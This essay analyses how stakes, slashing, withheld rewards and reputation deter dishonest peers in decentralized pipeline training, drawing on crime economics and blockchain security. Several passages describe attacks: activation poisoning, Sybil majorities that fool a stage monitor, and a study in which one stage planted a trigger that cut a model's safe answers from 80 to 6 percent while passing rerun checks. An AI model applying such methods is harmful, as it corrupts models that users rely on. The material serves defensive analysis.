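# Staking, Slashing and Reputation as Deterrents to Dishonest Peers in Pipeline Training over the Internet

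## Model training split among paid strangers

Pipeline training over the internet trains one large neural network on computers that belong to many different people. The organizers divide the model's layers into consecutive blocks, called stages, and each participant, or stage peer, runs one stage on their computer. Some of these training networks pay stage peers in tokens, units of a digital currency recorded on a blockchain. Many are also permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical and payment conditions can join without vetting. Each stranger then runs a part of the model that the other parts depend on, so a dishonest stage peer can waste everyone else's work or change what the finished model does. To deter dishonesty, the networks use, or plan to use, deposits they can confiscate, pay they can withhold and ratings they can lower.

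The simpler way to share the work is data parallelism. Every computer trains a complete copy of the model on its own portion of the data, and the participants average their corrections to it. Storing the whole model on every computer takes a great deal of memory. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025), which describes a pipeline network on the token platform Bittensor, gives a server with eight H100 data-center chips as an example of the hardware that large data-parallel runs require. Each peer training the 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B* (2026) ran eight of the newer B200s.

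Pipeline parallelism splits the layers, so a peer needs room for only one stage. Pluralis, a research group that trains models this way, reports in *Memory & Communication* that a stage fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) brought the method to unreliable machines on slow connections, using randomized routes that bypass peers who drop out. Later systems split both the layers and the data. In Pluralis's system, Agora, each device hosts one stage and several devices hold copies of that stage, so a batch can take any of several paths through the model (*What is Agora?*).

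### One batch through four stages

A sixteen-layer model can be split among four peers, each running a stage of four layers. The peer at stage one takes a piece of text from its share of the training data, turns it into vectors and runs the first four layers on them, producing a block of intermediate numbers called activations, h₁. The peer at stage two receives h₁ and runs layers five to eight, whose adjustable numbers (the parameters) are θ₂, to get h₂ = f₂(h₁; θ₂). It keeps a copy of h₁ and sends h₂ to the peer at stage three, which does the same with its own layers. The peer at stage four turns the last activations into predictions of the text and compares them with the real text to compute the loss L, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were.

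The peer at stage two then receives the gradient ∂L/∂h₂ back from stage three. For each number the peer had sent forward, this gradient gives how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. The peer uses the gradient and its saved input to compute ∂L/∂θ₂ and ∂L/∂h₁. It adjusts its own layers using ∂L/∂θ₂, which never leaves its machine, and sends ∂L/∂h₁ back to stage one so that the peer there can adjust its layers too.

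According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, each worker in Agora has no information about the pipeline except its own stage and a list of the peers at the next one, and it picks the least busy of those peers for each batch. Peers that hold the same stage also periodically average a rotating 5 percent of their parameters to keep their copies from drifting apart. A peer can therefore affect the model through both the numbers it passes to its neighbors and the parameters it contributes to the average.

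A toy pipeline with four stages shows how one peer's error affects the others. Each stage multiplies its input by one weight. All four weights are 1, the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, so the model needs no training. Now the peer at stage two sends 2 instead of 1. Stages three and four each pass on 2, and with a loss of half the squared error, L is ½. In the backward pass, the weight gradients are 2 at stage four, 2 at stage three and 1 at stage one. With a learning rate of 0.1, these three honest peers change their weights to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If stage two then returns to honest work with its weight still at 1, the model outputs 0.576 instead of 1, because the honest peers have changed weights that were already correct.

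Real layers are more complicated, but errors spread just as far. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) note in *SENTINEL*, a Pluralis proposal for monitoring the traffic between stages, that a corrupted activation affects the forward pass of every later layer and the backward pass of all layers. A corrupted gradient affects only the earlier layers. Activations are also orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, so an attacker can do more damage by corrupting them.

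The honest peer at stage three also cannot easily tell that something is wrong. In data parallelism, a coordinator receives many versions of the same correction and can discard an outlier, but the peer at stage three receives only one block of numbers, from one predecessor. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case, in which the predecessor sends only zeros and the next stage continues because it has no comparable value to check them against. The blocks are also large. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) puts one uncompressed activation at 67 MB for a 7.5-billion-parameter model and a text of about 4,000 word-pieces. That is nearly 17 million numbers, which take about five seconds to send over a 100-megabit connection. Pluralis compresses this about a hundredfold, which solves the speed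 problem but does not help the receiving peer judge whether the numbers are honest.

As an error spreads, it also becomes harder to tell which peer caused it. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that a corruption can grow as it passes through later layers and cross an alarm threshold only several stages on, where the monitor may flag an honest peer. A network that confiscated deposits on that signal alone could take that peer's deposit by mistake.

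### Why the networks pay, and whom they let in

Training runs for weeks, and someone has to pay for the electricity. *Go With The Flow* (2025) describes a pipeline design that assumes unpaid volunteers, but acknowledges that energy costs may deter many people. It suggests blockchain rewards because the network can distribute them instantly, tie them to an existing asset and extend them to more workers. *MAGNET* (2026) treats publicly verifiable payment as a system requirement, arguing that rational participants will not stay if they cannot check that the network credited their work.

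The first reason Pluralis' *Overview* gives for open admission is price: a gaming card that would otherwise sit idle costs its owner only the electricity. Open admission also lets university departments with old hardware take part, and training could continue, more slowly, if a government cut off access to rented chips. In the run that *Agora* (2026) reports, 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer cards, joined and left over 40 days while an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained. That count somewhat overstates the contributors' share of the work. In an undated snapshot of the run's dashboard by Pluralis, machines that Pluralis operated supplied 92 percent of the computing power and contributors' machines supplied 8 percent. The run is good evidence that outsiders can join such a network, but much weaker evidence that training can depend mainly on them.

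On an open network, one party can open many accounts and pose as many participants. These accounts are called Sybil identities. *The fifteen year struggle of decentralizing privacy-enhancing technology* (2014) recounts Douceur's 2002 proof that, without a central authority to certify participants, a Sybil attack is always possible unless all participants must identify themselves at the same time and spend something valuable to do so. Opening accounts on a token network is free. A wallet can generate new addresses at will, and at first only the holder of the key can know which of them belong together, as *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) points out. The fake accounts can then raise each other's reputation scores, as *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) describes for older file-sharing networks.

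In a pipeline, having many accounts at a single stage is especially useful to an attacker. The monitor that Dolatabadi and colleagues propose assumes that fewer than half of a stage's peers are malicious, so it treats a simultaneous deviation by more than half as a natural shift in the data. An attacker with eight accounts beside seven honest peers holds the majority that the monitor assumes is honest. If the network requires a deposit of 100 tokens per account, the attacker must lock up 800 tokens, but gets them back if nobody proves a fault.

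### Stake, slashing, withheld reward and reputation

That deposit is the stake, the tokens a peer must put down to take part. A peer who posts 100 tokens, works honestly and leaves gets the 100 back. Slashing means confiscating part or all of the stake after a proven fault. If the fine is 40 and a checker reruns one of the peer's batches and shows that the peer sent zeros, the peer leaves with 60. *MAGNET* describes slashing code that has passed its unit tests but has not yet been tested against adversaries on a public network.

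When a network withholds a reward, it doesn't pay the peer but leaves its deposit alone. In Quinque and colleagues' design, a validator (Bittensor's name for a participant who scores others) reruns part of the training of a miner (one who does the work), and the miner's pay depends on how many backward passes it has successfully processed. If a miner expects 10 tokens for a period and fails the check, under a strict rule it gets nothing for that period but keeps what it already had. A newcomer therefore risks only the cost of the work, whereas slashing can also take its deposit.

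Reputation is a score built from past conduct that decides a peer's later work, pay or influence. In a minimal version by Dolatabadi and colleagues, a monitor adds a point for each mild deviation, removes a point after 100 clean steps and bans the peer at five points. It bans a peer immediately for a deviation a hundred times the threshold. Removing points protects honest peers that have a passing glitch, but it also lets a peer repeatedly deviate mildly and then stay clean for 100 steps without ever getting near five points. A ban also does little to deter anyone who can return the next day under a new address, so reputation deters cheating only where a good rating takes time or money to build.

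The networks rely on these tools to different degrees. Bittensor withholds rewards and rates peers, while Pluralis wants to give contributors a share in the model. Gensyn designed a scheme in which a referee settles disputes over recomputed work, though Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* now presents it as a provider of verifiable AI judgments for information markets.

### Four kinds of dishonest peer

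The free rider wants to be paid without doing the computation. At stage two it might send a constant, random numbers or activations left over from a few steps earlier. Snewin gives the example of random gradients, which take less computation to produce than correct ones. Any harm to the model is an unwelcome by-product, since a rising loss draws attention. Anyone who reruns the batch can detect the cheating because the numbers do not match.

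A reward gamer tries to raise its score, and may put real effort into doing so. Pluralis credits contributors with points for presence and points for compute, and its *startup sequence* shows that presence points start accruing in an earlier phase than compute points. If presence points were worth money, a gamer would keep as many cheap machines connected as the rules allowed. Where the network pays per pass, a gamer would look for the least work that counts as a pass. The activations it sends may be faultless. It can be detected by a gap between its score and its usefulness to the model, but finding that gap requires a separate measure of usefulness. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still lists as an open problem incentive rules that resist manipulation and are efficient enough to enforce in real time. The line between reward gaming and free-riding is blurred, and one peer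 can do both.

A saboteur wants the run to slow down, go wrong or stop. It can flip the signs of its activations or add heavy noise to them, and *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes this sort of poisoning as easy for a malicious stage to carry out. Crude sabotage is visible in the loss of the whole model. But every stage contributes to that loss, and *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) cautions that monitoring it exposes the attack but doesn't necessarily identify the attacker. A patient saboteur can also keep each error small to make the sabotage harder to detect. Pluralis's overview of Agora lists defense against peers who join to disrupt training as future work.

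Someone who plants a hidden behavior wants a model that trains well, passes its tests and misbehaves when triggered. Ersoy and colleagues planted such a behavior from the second of four pipeline stages. Validation loss, the loss on text held back from training, barely moved, yet a trigger word in the prompt cut the model's rate of safe answers to harmful requests from 80 to 6 percent. The attacker altered its own layers gradually and sent the true output of those altered layers, so a checker who reran the stage with the attacker's current parameters would find a perfect match. To catch the change, the checker has to reproduce the parameter updates from one step to the next.

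Whether a penalty deters a peer depends on what that peer stands to gain and lose, which differs among these four. The free rider weighs only tokens and electricity. If skipping the work saves it 2 tokens but carries a one in twenty chance of being caught and losing a stake of 100, its expected loss is 5 tokens, so it does better to compute. The reward gamer also wants tokens, but slashing requires a proven fault, and the gamer may have followed every written rule. The saboteur gains from the failed run itself and treats the 100 tokens as an expense. The planter benefits only once people use the model, and by then the network may have paid the rewards and returned the deposit. Can a stake that the owner of a gaming card is willing to post, and that keeps a free rider honest, also stop someone who wants to ruin the model or plant a hidden behavior in it?

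## When a penalty outweighs the gain from cheating

A stage peer who cheats for money will stop when cheating costs more than it brings in. Suppose the peer gains g in every period in which it skips its work, mostly in saved electricity and computing time. The network checks any given period with probability q, the audit probability, and a check exposes this kind of cheating with probability d, the detection power. A caught peer loses its forfeitable value, written L from here on, which consists of its stake, its unpaid rewards and whatever its good standing is worth. The chance of getting caught in one period is q × d, so the expected loss is q × d × L, and cheating does not pay if

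g ≤ q × d × L.

A peer might save $5 a period by cheating. If the network checks one period in 20 (q = 0.05) and a check exposes nine cheats in ten (d = 0.9), the peer has a 4.5 percent chance of being caught each time it cheats, so the penalty L must be at least $5 / 0.045, or about $111. That is also the peer's average total gain if it cheats in every period, since it lasts about 22.2 periods and saves $5 in each.

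Suppose the peer finds a way to cheat that a check exposes only one time in a hundred. The peer goes uncaught for 2,000 periods on average and collects $10,000, so L has to be $10,000. More frequent checks cannot make up for a smaller L, because with L at $111, even a check in every period would give an expected loss of only $1.11, against a gain of $5. The value of d also depends on how the peer cheats. Rerunning a batch will expose a peer that sends zeros, but a small error may pass as a rounding difference.

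This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation differs. In his formula, an offender who gains Y and faces a fine f with probability p has an expected utility of p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is indifferent to risk, U is the amount of money, so the formula reduces to Y − p × f, and cheating brings no expected gain if Y ≤ p × f. This is the inequality above, with g for Y, q × d for p and L for f.

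Since only the product p × f matters to such an offender, a network could check almost nobody and demand enormous stakes. Becker reaches the same conclusion for risk-neutral offenders, because catching people is expensive and collecting fines is cheap. But he also cites studies of seven felonies in the United States, which found that the chance of conviction usually deterred offenders more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, that means the offenders liked risk. If people who cheat training networks are similar, doubling the checks deters them more than doubling the stakes.

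Penalties are also limited, because an anonymous peer can lose only what the network already controls. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial, but everyone would first have to deposit an infinite number of tokens.

### What a caught peer can lose

A peer with a stake of $60, unpaid rewards of $13 and standing worth $38 has an L of $111, if the network confiscates the whole stake. The first two amounts are easy to look up. Standing is worth the future profit that disappears with it. Let a peer in good standing earn π each period beyond what its computer could earn elsewhere. Let δ be the weight it gives to income one period later, allowing for impatience and for the chance that the network stops paying. Its standing is then worth

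V = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ / (1 − δ).

At $2 a period and δ = 0.95, V is $38. If the peer doubts that the network will last and δ is 0.8, V is only $8.

This assumes that a banned peer stays banned. If it can return under a new address and immediately earn $2 a period again, losing its old standing costs it nothing. If newcomers go unpaid for their first four periods, the ban costs it four periods of profit, about $7 instead of $38.

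*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how free names affect cooperation in online communities. In its model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. Players with permanent names can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. That punishment fails when names are free, but cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting bad treatment from established players until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better. An open network with free accounts therefore has to treat honest newcomers with some suspicion if reputation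 is to deter cheating.

Charging for each new name avoids suspicion of newcomers but can exclude people. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. Cheating once gains a player 1 point, so the fee must reach 100 to cancel that gain for a wealthy player. Paying it would take 100 points from a poor player, who can expect only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation and so stays away. A refundable stake is less of a burden, but the owner of a gaming card still has to find the money. Friedman and Resnick mention such a bond as an alternative, though it requires a central authority to decide who broke the rules.

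A peer's reputation also loses value as a run nears its end. In the last period the peer has no future profit to lose, unless its reputation carries over to another run. Friedman and Resnick exclude this case by having players exit at random, but they acknowledge that people who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go.

The stake can cover that last period only while the network still holds it. If checks take up to ten days and a peer can withdraw in three, it can cheat on its last day and leave with its whole stake. The stake therefore has to stay locked until the network has finished checking the peer's last period and settled any dispute. In *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (Li and Dahmani, 2023), validators lock their stakes for the whole task cycle, which includes a window in which anyone can challenge their reports. The lock also costs honest participants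 whatever they could have earned on the money elsewhere. At 10 percent a year, a ten-week lock costs about $2 on a stake of $111 and $192 on $10,000.

An owner can weaken the deterrent by splitting a stake across Sybil identities. Someone with $1,110 can put it all behind one account or put $111 behind each of ten. If each account can gain $5 by cheating, the inequality still holds for all ten. It fails if the network lets the owner split the money across 100 accounts at $11.10 each, because each account can then gain $5 against an expected loss of 50 cents. A minimum stake per account prevents this. Tying pay to the size of the stake also helps, and Li and Dahmani do this for validators so that nobody profits from opening extra accounts.

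Neither rule helps much against an owner who needs to cheat only once. An owner with everything behind one account risks $1,110, but one who splits it evenly across ten accounts can cheat from one, risk only $111, and keep the other nine in good standing.

### Who pays for the checking

The inequality treats q as fixed, but q depends on someone checking the work, which costs money. In 2015 Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena called the resulting problem the verifier's dilemma. If penalties stop all cheating, a checker who reruns the work always finds it correct, and could save money by reporting success without looking. Once enough checkers do this, q falls and cheating becomes profitable again.

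The blockchain Ethereum had this problem while it still relied on miners, who competed to add blocks of transactions by solving computational puzzles. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* that miners received no reward for verifying blocks, although the network depended on them to do it.

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) suggests paying a bounty to people who find errors and fining those who raise false alarms. But a bounty pays only when there are errors to find. Zhao and colleagues show that in a simple scheme of random checks, checkers do best by not checking once the share of dishonest work falls below the cost of a check divided by the extra pay for finding a cheat. If a check costs $5 and finding a cheat pays $500 more than passing honest work, checkers stop when less than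 1 percent of the work is dishonest.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a more general result. If checkers can report only "success" or "fail", and honest checking has any cost, no payment rule gives a Nash equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing only their own behavior) in which workers and checkers are both always honest. If workers were certain to be honest, "success" would always be the right report, so a checker could submit it without checking and avoid the cost.

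Servers and the validators who check them settle into a mixture of some cheating and some checking. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, calculate an example for AI inference, which means running a finished model for customers. Answering a request costs a server C and earns it 1.2C, and a server caught cheating loses 150C. A validator who catches a fraud makes a net 100C. Validators break even on checking when one answer in 101 is fraudulent, and servers earn the same on average from cheating as from honest work when validators check about one answer in 151. Undetected frauds then make up 0.98 percent of answers, or about one every two days for a customer who sends 50 requests a day.

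If the server's penalty doubles, validators need to check only half as often to keep servers indifferent between cheating and working honestly. The fraud rate stays at one in 101 because it depends only on the validators' own costs and rewards. Adding validators does not help either, according to *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023), which studies blockchain systems that accept a result unless someone challenges it, because validators share the bounty and can leave the work to one another. Undetected fraud falls when validators lose larger stakes for letting a false claim through.

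### Making lazy checkers visible

Zhang and Wang propose a protocol that decides at random when to check a result, instead of leaving that decision to the checkers. A randomly chosen server first computes a result. With a fixed probability p, the protocol then picks one or more other servers to compute the same thing without seeing the first answer. If the answers match, the network pays everyone. If they differ, it determines who was wrong and fines them. A lazy checker can no longer simply write "success", because it has to produce the answer itself.

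With one checker, everyone does best by being honest if

p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of the computation, R the reward, S the fine and r the share of the network that the cheat controls. This is the deterrence inequality in another form. The cheat saves C and loses R + S when caught, and it escapes if the checker turns out to be one of its own accounts, which happens with probability r. With the penalty of 150C from the earlier example and r = 10 percent, the network needs to recheck only 0.735 percent of answers.

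That small number depends on strong assumptions. Zhang and Wang assume that wrong answers match only if the servers collude. But two servers that independently run the same smaller model to save money would give identical answers, since the protocol makes all servers use the same arithmetic and random seed. Zhang and Wang also assume that an undetected cheat gains no more than the ordinary reward, which leaves out any outside gain. Zhao and colleagues object to checking so rarely, because it requires large stakes and lets most cheats through. In the example, a server that cheats once has a better than 99 percent chance of going undetected.

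Zhao and colleagues designed a scheme in which one worker trains the entire model and divides the job into segments of time. At the end of each segment, the worker publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that commits it to the model's current parameters. Verifiers choose segments at random, ask for the parameters from the start and end of each, and redo the training. The scheme fixes the random seeds, so redoing an honestly trained segment should give the same result. Zhao and colleagues call the scheme incentive-secure if, even when some cheating goes undetected, a worker who trains only part of the job honestly always expects to earn less than one who trains all of it.

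To keep the verifiers working, the worker plants "flags" for them to find by training some segments with one of two alternative seeds. Both seeds are valid, so the flags don't spoil later training as real errors would. The worker commits in advance to which segments carry flags. A verifier earns a bonus for naming the right flag, but has to rerun the segment to identify it. A guess is wrong half the time, which leads to a fine. If a fifth of the segments carry flags, the bonus must exceed eleven times the cost of one rerun. A verifier who checks five segments can expect to find one flag, and so earns more than the cost of eleven reruns for doing about six. *SEDULity* (2025), a later design for blockchains that use training as their computational work, adapts the idea by adding a random flag to the seed of every segment and paying verifiers extra to find it.

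The flags weaken checks somewhat. A worker can claim that a segment it never trained was a flag, and a check then exposes the lie only half the time. If the worker colludes with one of the five verifiers, that chance falls to 5 in 16, and with two, to 1 in 8.

The scheme needs less checking when a caught worker loses more. For a job of 1,000 segments that pays twice what it costs, with no rival workers and a d of one half, the conditions that Zhao and colleagues derive call for checking 31 segments if a caught worker merely goes unpaid, and two if it also loses a stake equal to the reward. Withholding pay is enough here because the worker risks the reward for the whole job, but a network that pays every few hours has much less to withhold.

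Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on small image classifiers that fit on one graphics card. In a pipeline, a checker would need the activations and gradients that the neighboring peers sent during the segment, as well as a copy of the checked peer's parameters.

### A condition for honest validators

Li and Dahmani combine stake, detection and outside gain in one theorem. In their network, a customer posts a training task, each miner submits a complete trained model, and validators score the models on test data. Anyone can recompute a score and challenge a false one. A validator does best by reporting the true score if

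q·φ·s ≥ B_max + (c_V − c_V^bad).

Here q is the chance that someone successfully challenges a false report, so it corresponds to q × d in the earlier inequality. The validator stakes s, and the network slashes a fraction φ of it. B_max is the most a validator could gain from a false report outside the network's rewards, for example as a bribe. Honest scoring costs c_V and a false report costs c_V^bad, which is usually less because the validator can skip the computation. The left side is the expected slash, and the right side is the outside gain plus the cost saved by not scoring honestly.

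If a validator can save $5 by cheating, has no outside gain and faces a 4.5 percent chance of a successful challenge, the stake needed to deter it is $111 when the network slashes everything and $222 when it slashes half. A $1,000 bribe raises the required stake to about $22,300, even with full slashing.

The last step of the published proof omits the pay that a false report earns when nobody successfully challenges it. The result still holds if a false report earns no more than an honest one would have, and Li and Dahmani's rule of paying validators by stake ensures this condition.

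A second condition in the theorem has a more serious weakness. It requires that a challenger's expected share of the slashed stake cover the cost of a challenge, so that someone has a reason to check reports. But Li and Dahmani calculate this reward assuming that the challenged report is false. A challenger who has to recompute a hundred scores to find one false report pays for all hundred recomputations, so the verifier's dilemma remains.

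The theorem also assumes a known limit on outside gain, B_max, which is needed to work out how large s should be. It does not cover stage peers, because Li and Dahmani deliberately exclude the case of several miners training one model, which would make security and agreement much more complicated. Validators can score a whole model on test data, but they cannot score a single stage this way.

### Honest peers who fail a check

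Every check has some chance e of falsely accusing an honest peer, so such a peer loses q × e × L per period on average. If the network still checks one period in 20 and falsely accuses a peer in one of every hundred checks of honest work, the average loss is less than 6 cents when L is $111 but $5 when L is $10,000. At the larger penalty, a peer that earns a profit of $2 a period would leave.

A network that sets L just high enough to deter a gain of g costs each honest peer g × e / d per period on average. Lowering that cost requires a more accurate check, because a larger stake does not improve the ratio of e to d. In the $10,000 example, e and d are both 1 percent, so an honest peer is as likely to incur the penalty as a cheat.

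Peers with faulty hardware fare worst. A card with failing memory might fail one check in ten, which would cost its honest owner about 56 cents a period at the lower L and $50 at the higher L.

One way to keep such people is to limit the penalty. *TRUST* (2026), a framework in which auditors vote on segments of an AI system's work, sets rewards and penalties so that an honest auditor who is wrong 30 percent of the time still makes a profit. A correct vote earns 6 units, and a wrong vote loses 8 units with a probability of at most one half. The honest auditor therefore earns an average of at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote. If the penalty rose above 28 units, the same auditor would lose money on average at the highest slashing rate.

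An earlier version, *TRUST* (2025), makes slashing less likely as an auditor's reputation rises. This protects experienced auditors who make occasional mistakes, but it also protects a cheat who first builds a good reputation.

Networks cannot excuse faults just because they look accidental, either. Friedman and Resnick explain that if players went unpunished for mistakes, others would cheat and claim to have made one. A peer whose card has failing memory and a peer who sends made-up numbers to save electricity can both fail the same rerun. If the network slashes both, large stakes will drive away the owners of old and unreliable machines, including some of the people open admission was meant to attract.

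## Attackers whose goal is damage or a planted behavior

A free rider cannot gain more than the skipped work would have cost. A saboteur or a planter also has an outside gain, written B, such as a rival developer's benefit from a failed run or a criminal's profit from a model with a hidden behavior. If an attack lasts one period, B joins the saved costs on the left side of the deterrence inequality:

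g + B ≤ q × d × L.

The network's designers can estimate g from the price of electricity and computing time, but to estimate B they would need to know who the attacker is and what they want.

### The stake as a price

Corrupting a model usually takes many periods. Suppose the corruption is as hard to detect as the cheating in the earlier $10,000 example, so the attacker's chance of getting caught is 0.0005 per period. Over 1,000 periods, the attacker escapes with probability

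(1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The network catches the attacker in the other 39 percent of cases. If it then confiscates a $10,000 stake, the average loss across all cases is about $3,900. That is just enough to deter the free rider who saves $5 a period, but an attacker with a large outside gain can accept it as a cost of the attack.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on B, and on whether the attacker still gets B after getting caught. A saboteur who has already ruined weeks of training does. Someone who plants a hidden behavior does not, if the network finds the corruption before release and throws the damaged version away. The attacker's average profit or loss is then:

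| Outside gain B | Attacker keeps B after getting caught | Attacker loses B after getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$2,900 | −$3,300 |
| $5,000 | +$1,100 | −$900 |
| $50,000 | +$46,100 | +$26,400 |
| $1,000,000 | +$996,100 | +$602,500 |

The stake would have to be about $1.5 million to deter a planter with a B of $1 million, and $2.5 million to deter a saboteur who keeps the gain. The network doesn't know which peer is the attacker, so it would have to demand the same stake from everyone. Even at the lower figure, the 330 contributor nodes in Agora's run would have had to lock up a total of more than $500 million.

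The network's rewards lower the cost of an attack, because an attacker who plants a behavior but otherwise does the work gets paid like everyone else. At a profit of $2 a period, the attacker earns about $1,600 on average, which cuts the net cost to about $2,400.

Better detection would change these figures much more than a larger stake would. If the chance of getting caught were 4.5 percent per period, as in the earlier free-rider example, nobody could realistically expect to go undetected for 1,000 periods, so a planter who needed that long would get nothing, however large B was. But a saboteur who could do the damage in one period would still pay only $450 on average.

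### Goldfinger attacks and bets against the token

*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) named this kind of attacker after Auric Goldfinger, the James Bond villain who wanted to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own would be worth more. In a Goldfinger attack on Bitcoin, someone destroys the currency to gain something outside it. The attacker might be a government that wants to stop illegal trade, a protest movement, or an investor who has bet on a fall in the price. Kroll and colleagues thought governments the most plausible. They doubted that a protest movement could raise the money, and in 2013 nobody seemed able to place a large enough bet.

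Kroll and colleagues model the attack as a game between an attacker, who values destroying Bitcoin at A, and its holders, who value keeping it at W. The holders first decide how much to pay the miners, whose computers secure the ledger. The attacker can then destroy the currency by outspending the miners. The holders can prevent this by paying the miners A, which the researchers describe as a tax on the Bitcoin economy, but they will not pay that much if A is greater than W.

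The holders do worse when they have to guess A. Suppose the currency is worth $10 million to them and A could be anything from zero to $20 million, with every value equally likely. Their best choice is to spend $5 million, and the currency then survives only a quarter of the time. A believable threat alone might destroy the currency, because holders who expect an attack may leave.

A Bitcoin attacker has to outspend all the honest miners, but an attacker at one pipeline stage posts one stake and loses it only if caught. The earlier backdoor experiment needed control of only one stage out of four, so honest peers who join the other stages add to the network's total deposits without making that attack more expensive. Honest peers at the attacker's stage do help, because they dilute the attacker's share of the averaged parameters, and the attacker may need more accounts to compensate.

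An investor can profit from a network's failure by short selling its token. A short seller borrows tokens, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return, keeping the difference if the price has fallen. An attacker who shorts $100,000 worth of tokens and causes a 30 percent fall makes $30,000 before fees, against an expected penalty of $3,900. Doubling the position doubles B without changing the stake.

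The size of the short position depends on how many tokens other people will lend and what they charge. Bitcoin as a whole was worth just over $1 billion when Kroll and colleagues judged the market too small, so their judgment may not apply to a larger market today. It may still apply to a small training network whose token nobody lends. Sabotage can move the price as soon as the run visibly fails, but a planted behavior can move it only once the public finds out.

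A short position can also offset the loss of the attacker's stake. Suppose the attacker stakes 10,000 tokens, bought at $1 each, and shorts another 10,000 at the same price. If the attack drives the price to zero, the short position earns back the $10,000, and the tokens the network confiscates are worthless. The network could avoid this by requiring stakes in a currency whose price doesn't depend on the training run.

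### The cost of buying security

Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, argued that Bitcoin would be attacked if it became economically important enough, for instance as a store of value like gold. Budish (2024) develops the argument more fully in *Trust at Scale*. Because anyone can mine, miners keep joining until their total costs equal their total rewards. An attacker needs a majority of the computing power, so an attack costs roughly what the honest miners spend while it lasts, which is also what the network pays them. To be secure, the network must therefore keep paying miners amounts that are large compared with what an attacker could gain from a single attack.

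By Budish's figures, Bitcoin has paid its miners about $36 million a day in recent years, so matching their computing power for a day would cost about the same. If the potential gain from an attack grows tenfold, the daily payment must also grow tenfold to deter it. In the best case for the attacker, the net cost is zero, because the attacker collects the rewards honest miners would have earned.

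Budish compares this to a bank that relies entirely on guards. An ordinary bank needs only a few guards because it can call the police and a robber risks prison. The same police and courts protect many banks. A network of anonymous peers has no police or courts to rely on, so it has to pay for more protection whenever the possible gain from an attack rises.

Budish estimates that an attack becomes three to four orders of magnitude more expensive if attackers lose their capital as well as their running costs. For a peer with a $10,000 stake, the running cost is the $192 of interest lost during a ten-week lock. An attacker who avoids slashing pays only that interest and keeps the $10,000.

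Budish considers several ways attackers might lose their capital. The currency might collapse, but that also hurts honest holders and is what a saboteur wants. The courts might punish the attacker, but then the network depends on the legal system it was supposed to do without. Slashing is meant to provide the remaining option, in which the network confiscates the attacker's capital and leaves everyone else's alone.

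Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, work out when a blockchain can do this. They study attacks that make honest participants accept conflicting records of transactions. For slashing to work, the attack must leave evidence that identifies some of the culprits. Honest participants must see that evidence before the culprits can sell their tokens, and must then agree on whose stake to take.

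They prove that a network can meet these conditions if attackers hold less than two-thirds of the stake, all honest stakeholders stay active and messages arrive within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no network can guarantee that it will punish attackers who hold a third of the stake, because they may sell their stake before anyone notices the attack. This is why Ethereum, which now relies on staking instead of mining, makes stakeholders wait a long time to withdraw their stake.

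Good evidence of an attack is easier to get on a blockchain than in a training run. A culprit on a blockchain signs votes for two conflicting blocks, which no honest participant would do, but a peer who gradually alters its own layers doesn't have to sign anything contradictory. Budish and colleagues leave out attacks that merely stall the network, partly because a deliberate delay can look like a slow connection. A stage peer can slow down a training run in the same way.

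Their definition of an expensive attack also ignores outside gains, including profits from short selling. If an attacker loses a $10,000 stake and makes $30,000 on a short position, the attack counts as expensive even though the attacker comes out $20,000 ahead.

### Harm that exceeds the deposit

Accident law has a similar problem with people who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability like one with $30,000 of liability. In his model, when people are liable for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take more care. Similarly, an anonymous stage peer with an L of $111 has no more reason to avoid a million dollars of damage than to avoid $111. Shavell's injurers don't want the accident and are careless only to save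 effort, whereas a saboteur wants the damage.

A required stake resembles a minimum asset requirement, which lets only people with enough money take part in a risky activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best requirement is always lower than the harm a participant could cause. If the requirement is set slightly below the full harm, the people it newly admits could still pay for almost all the harm, so they behave almost as they should, and some of them bring benefits that the stricter rule would have shut out. A training network that takes its honest peers' interests into account faces the same tradeoff, and the stake that suits those peers best may be far too small to deter an attacker with a large B.

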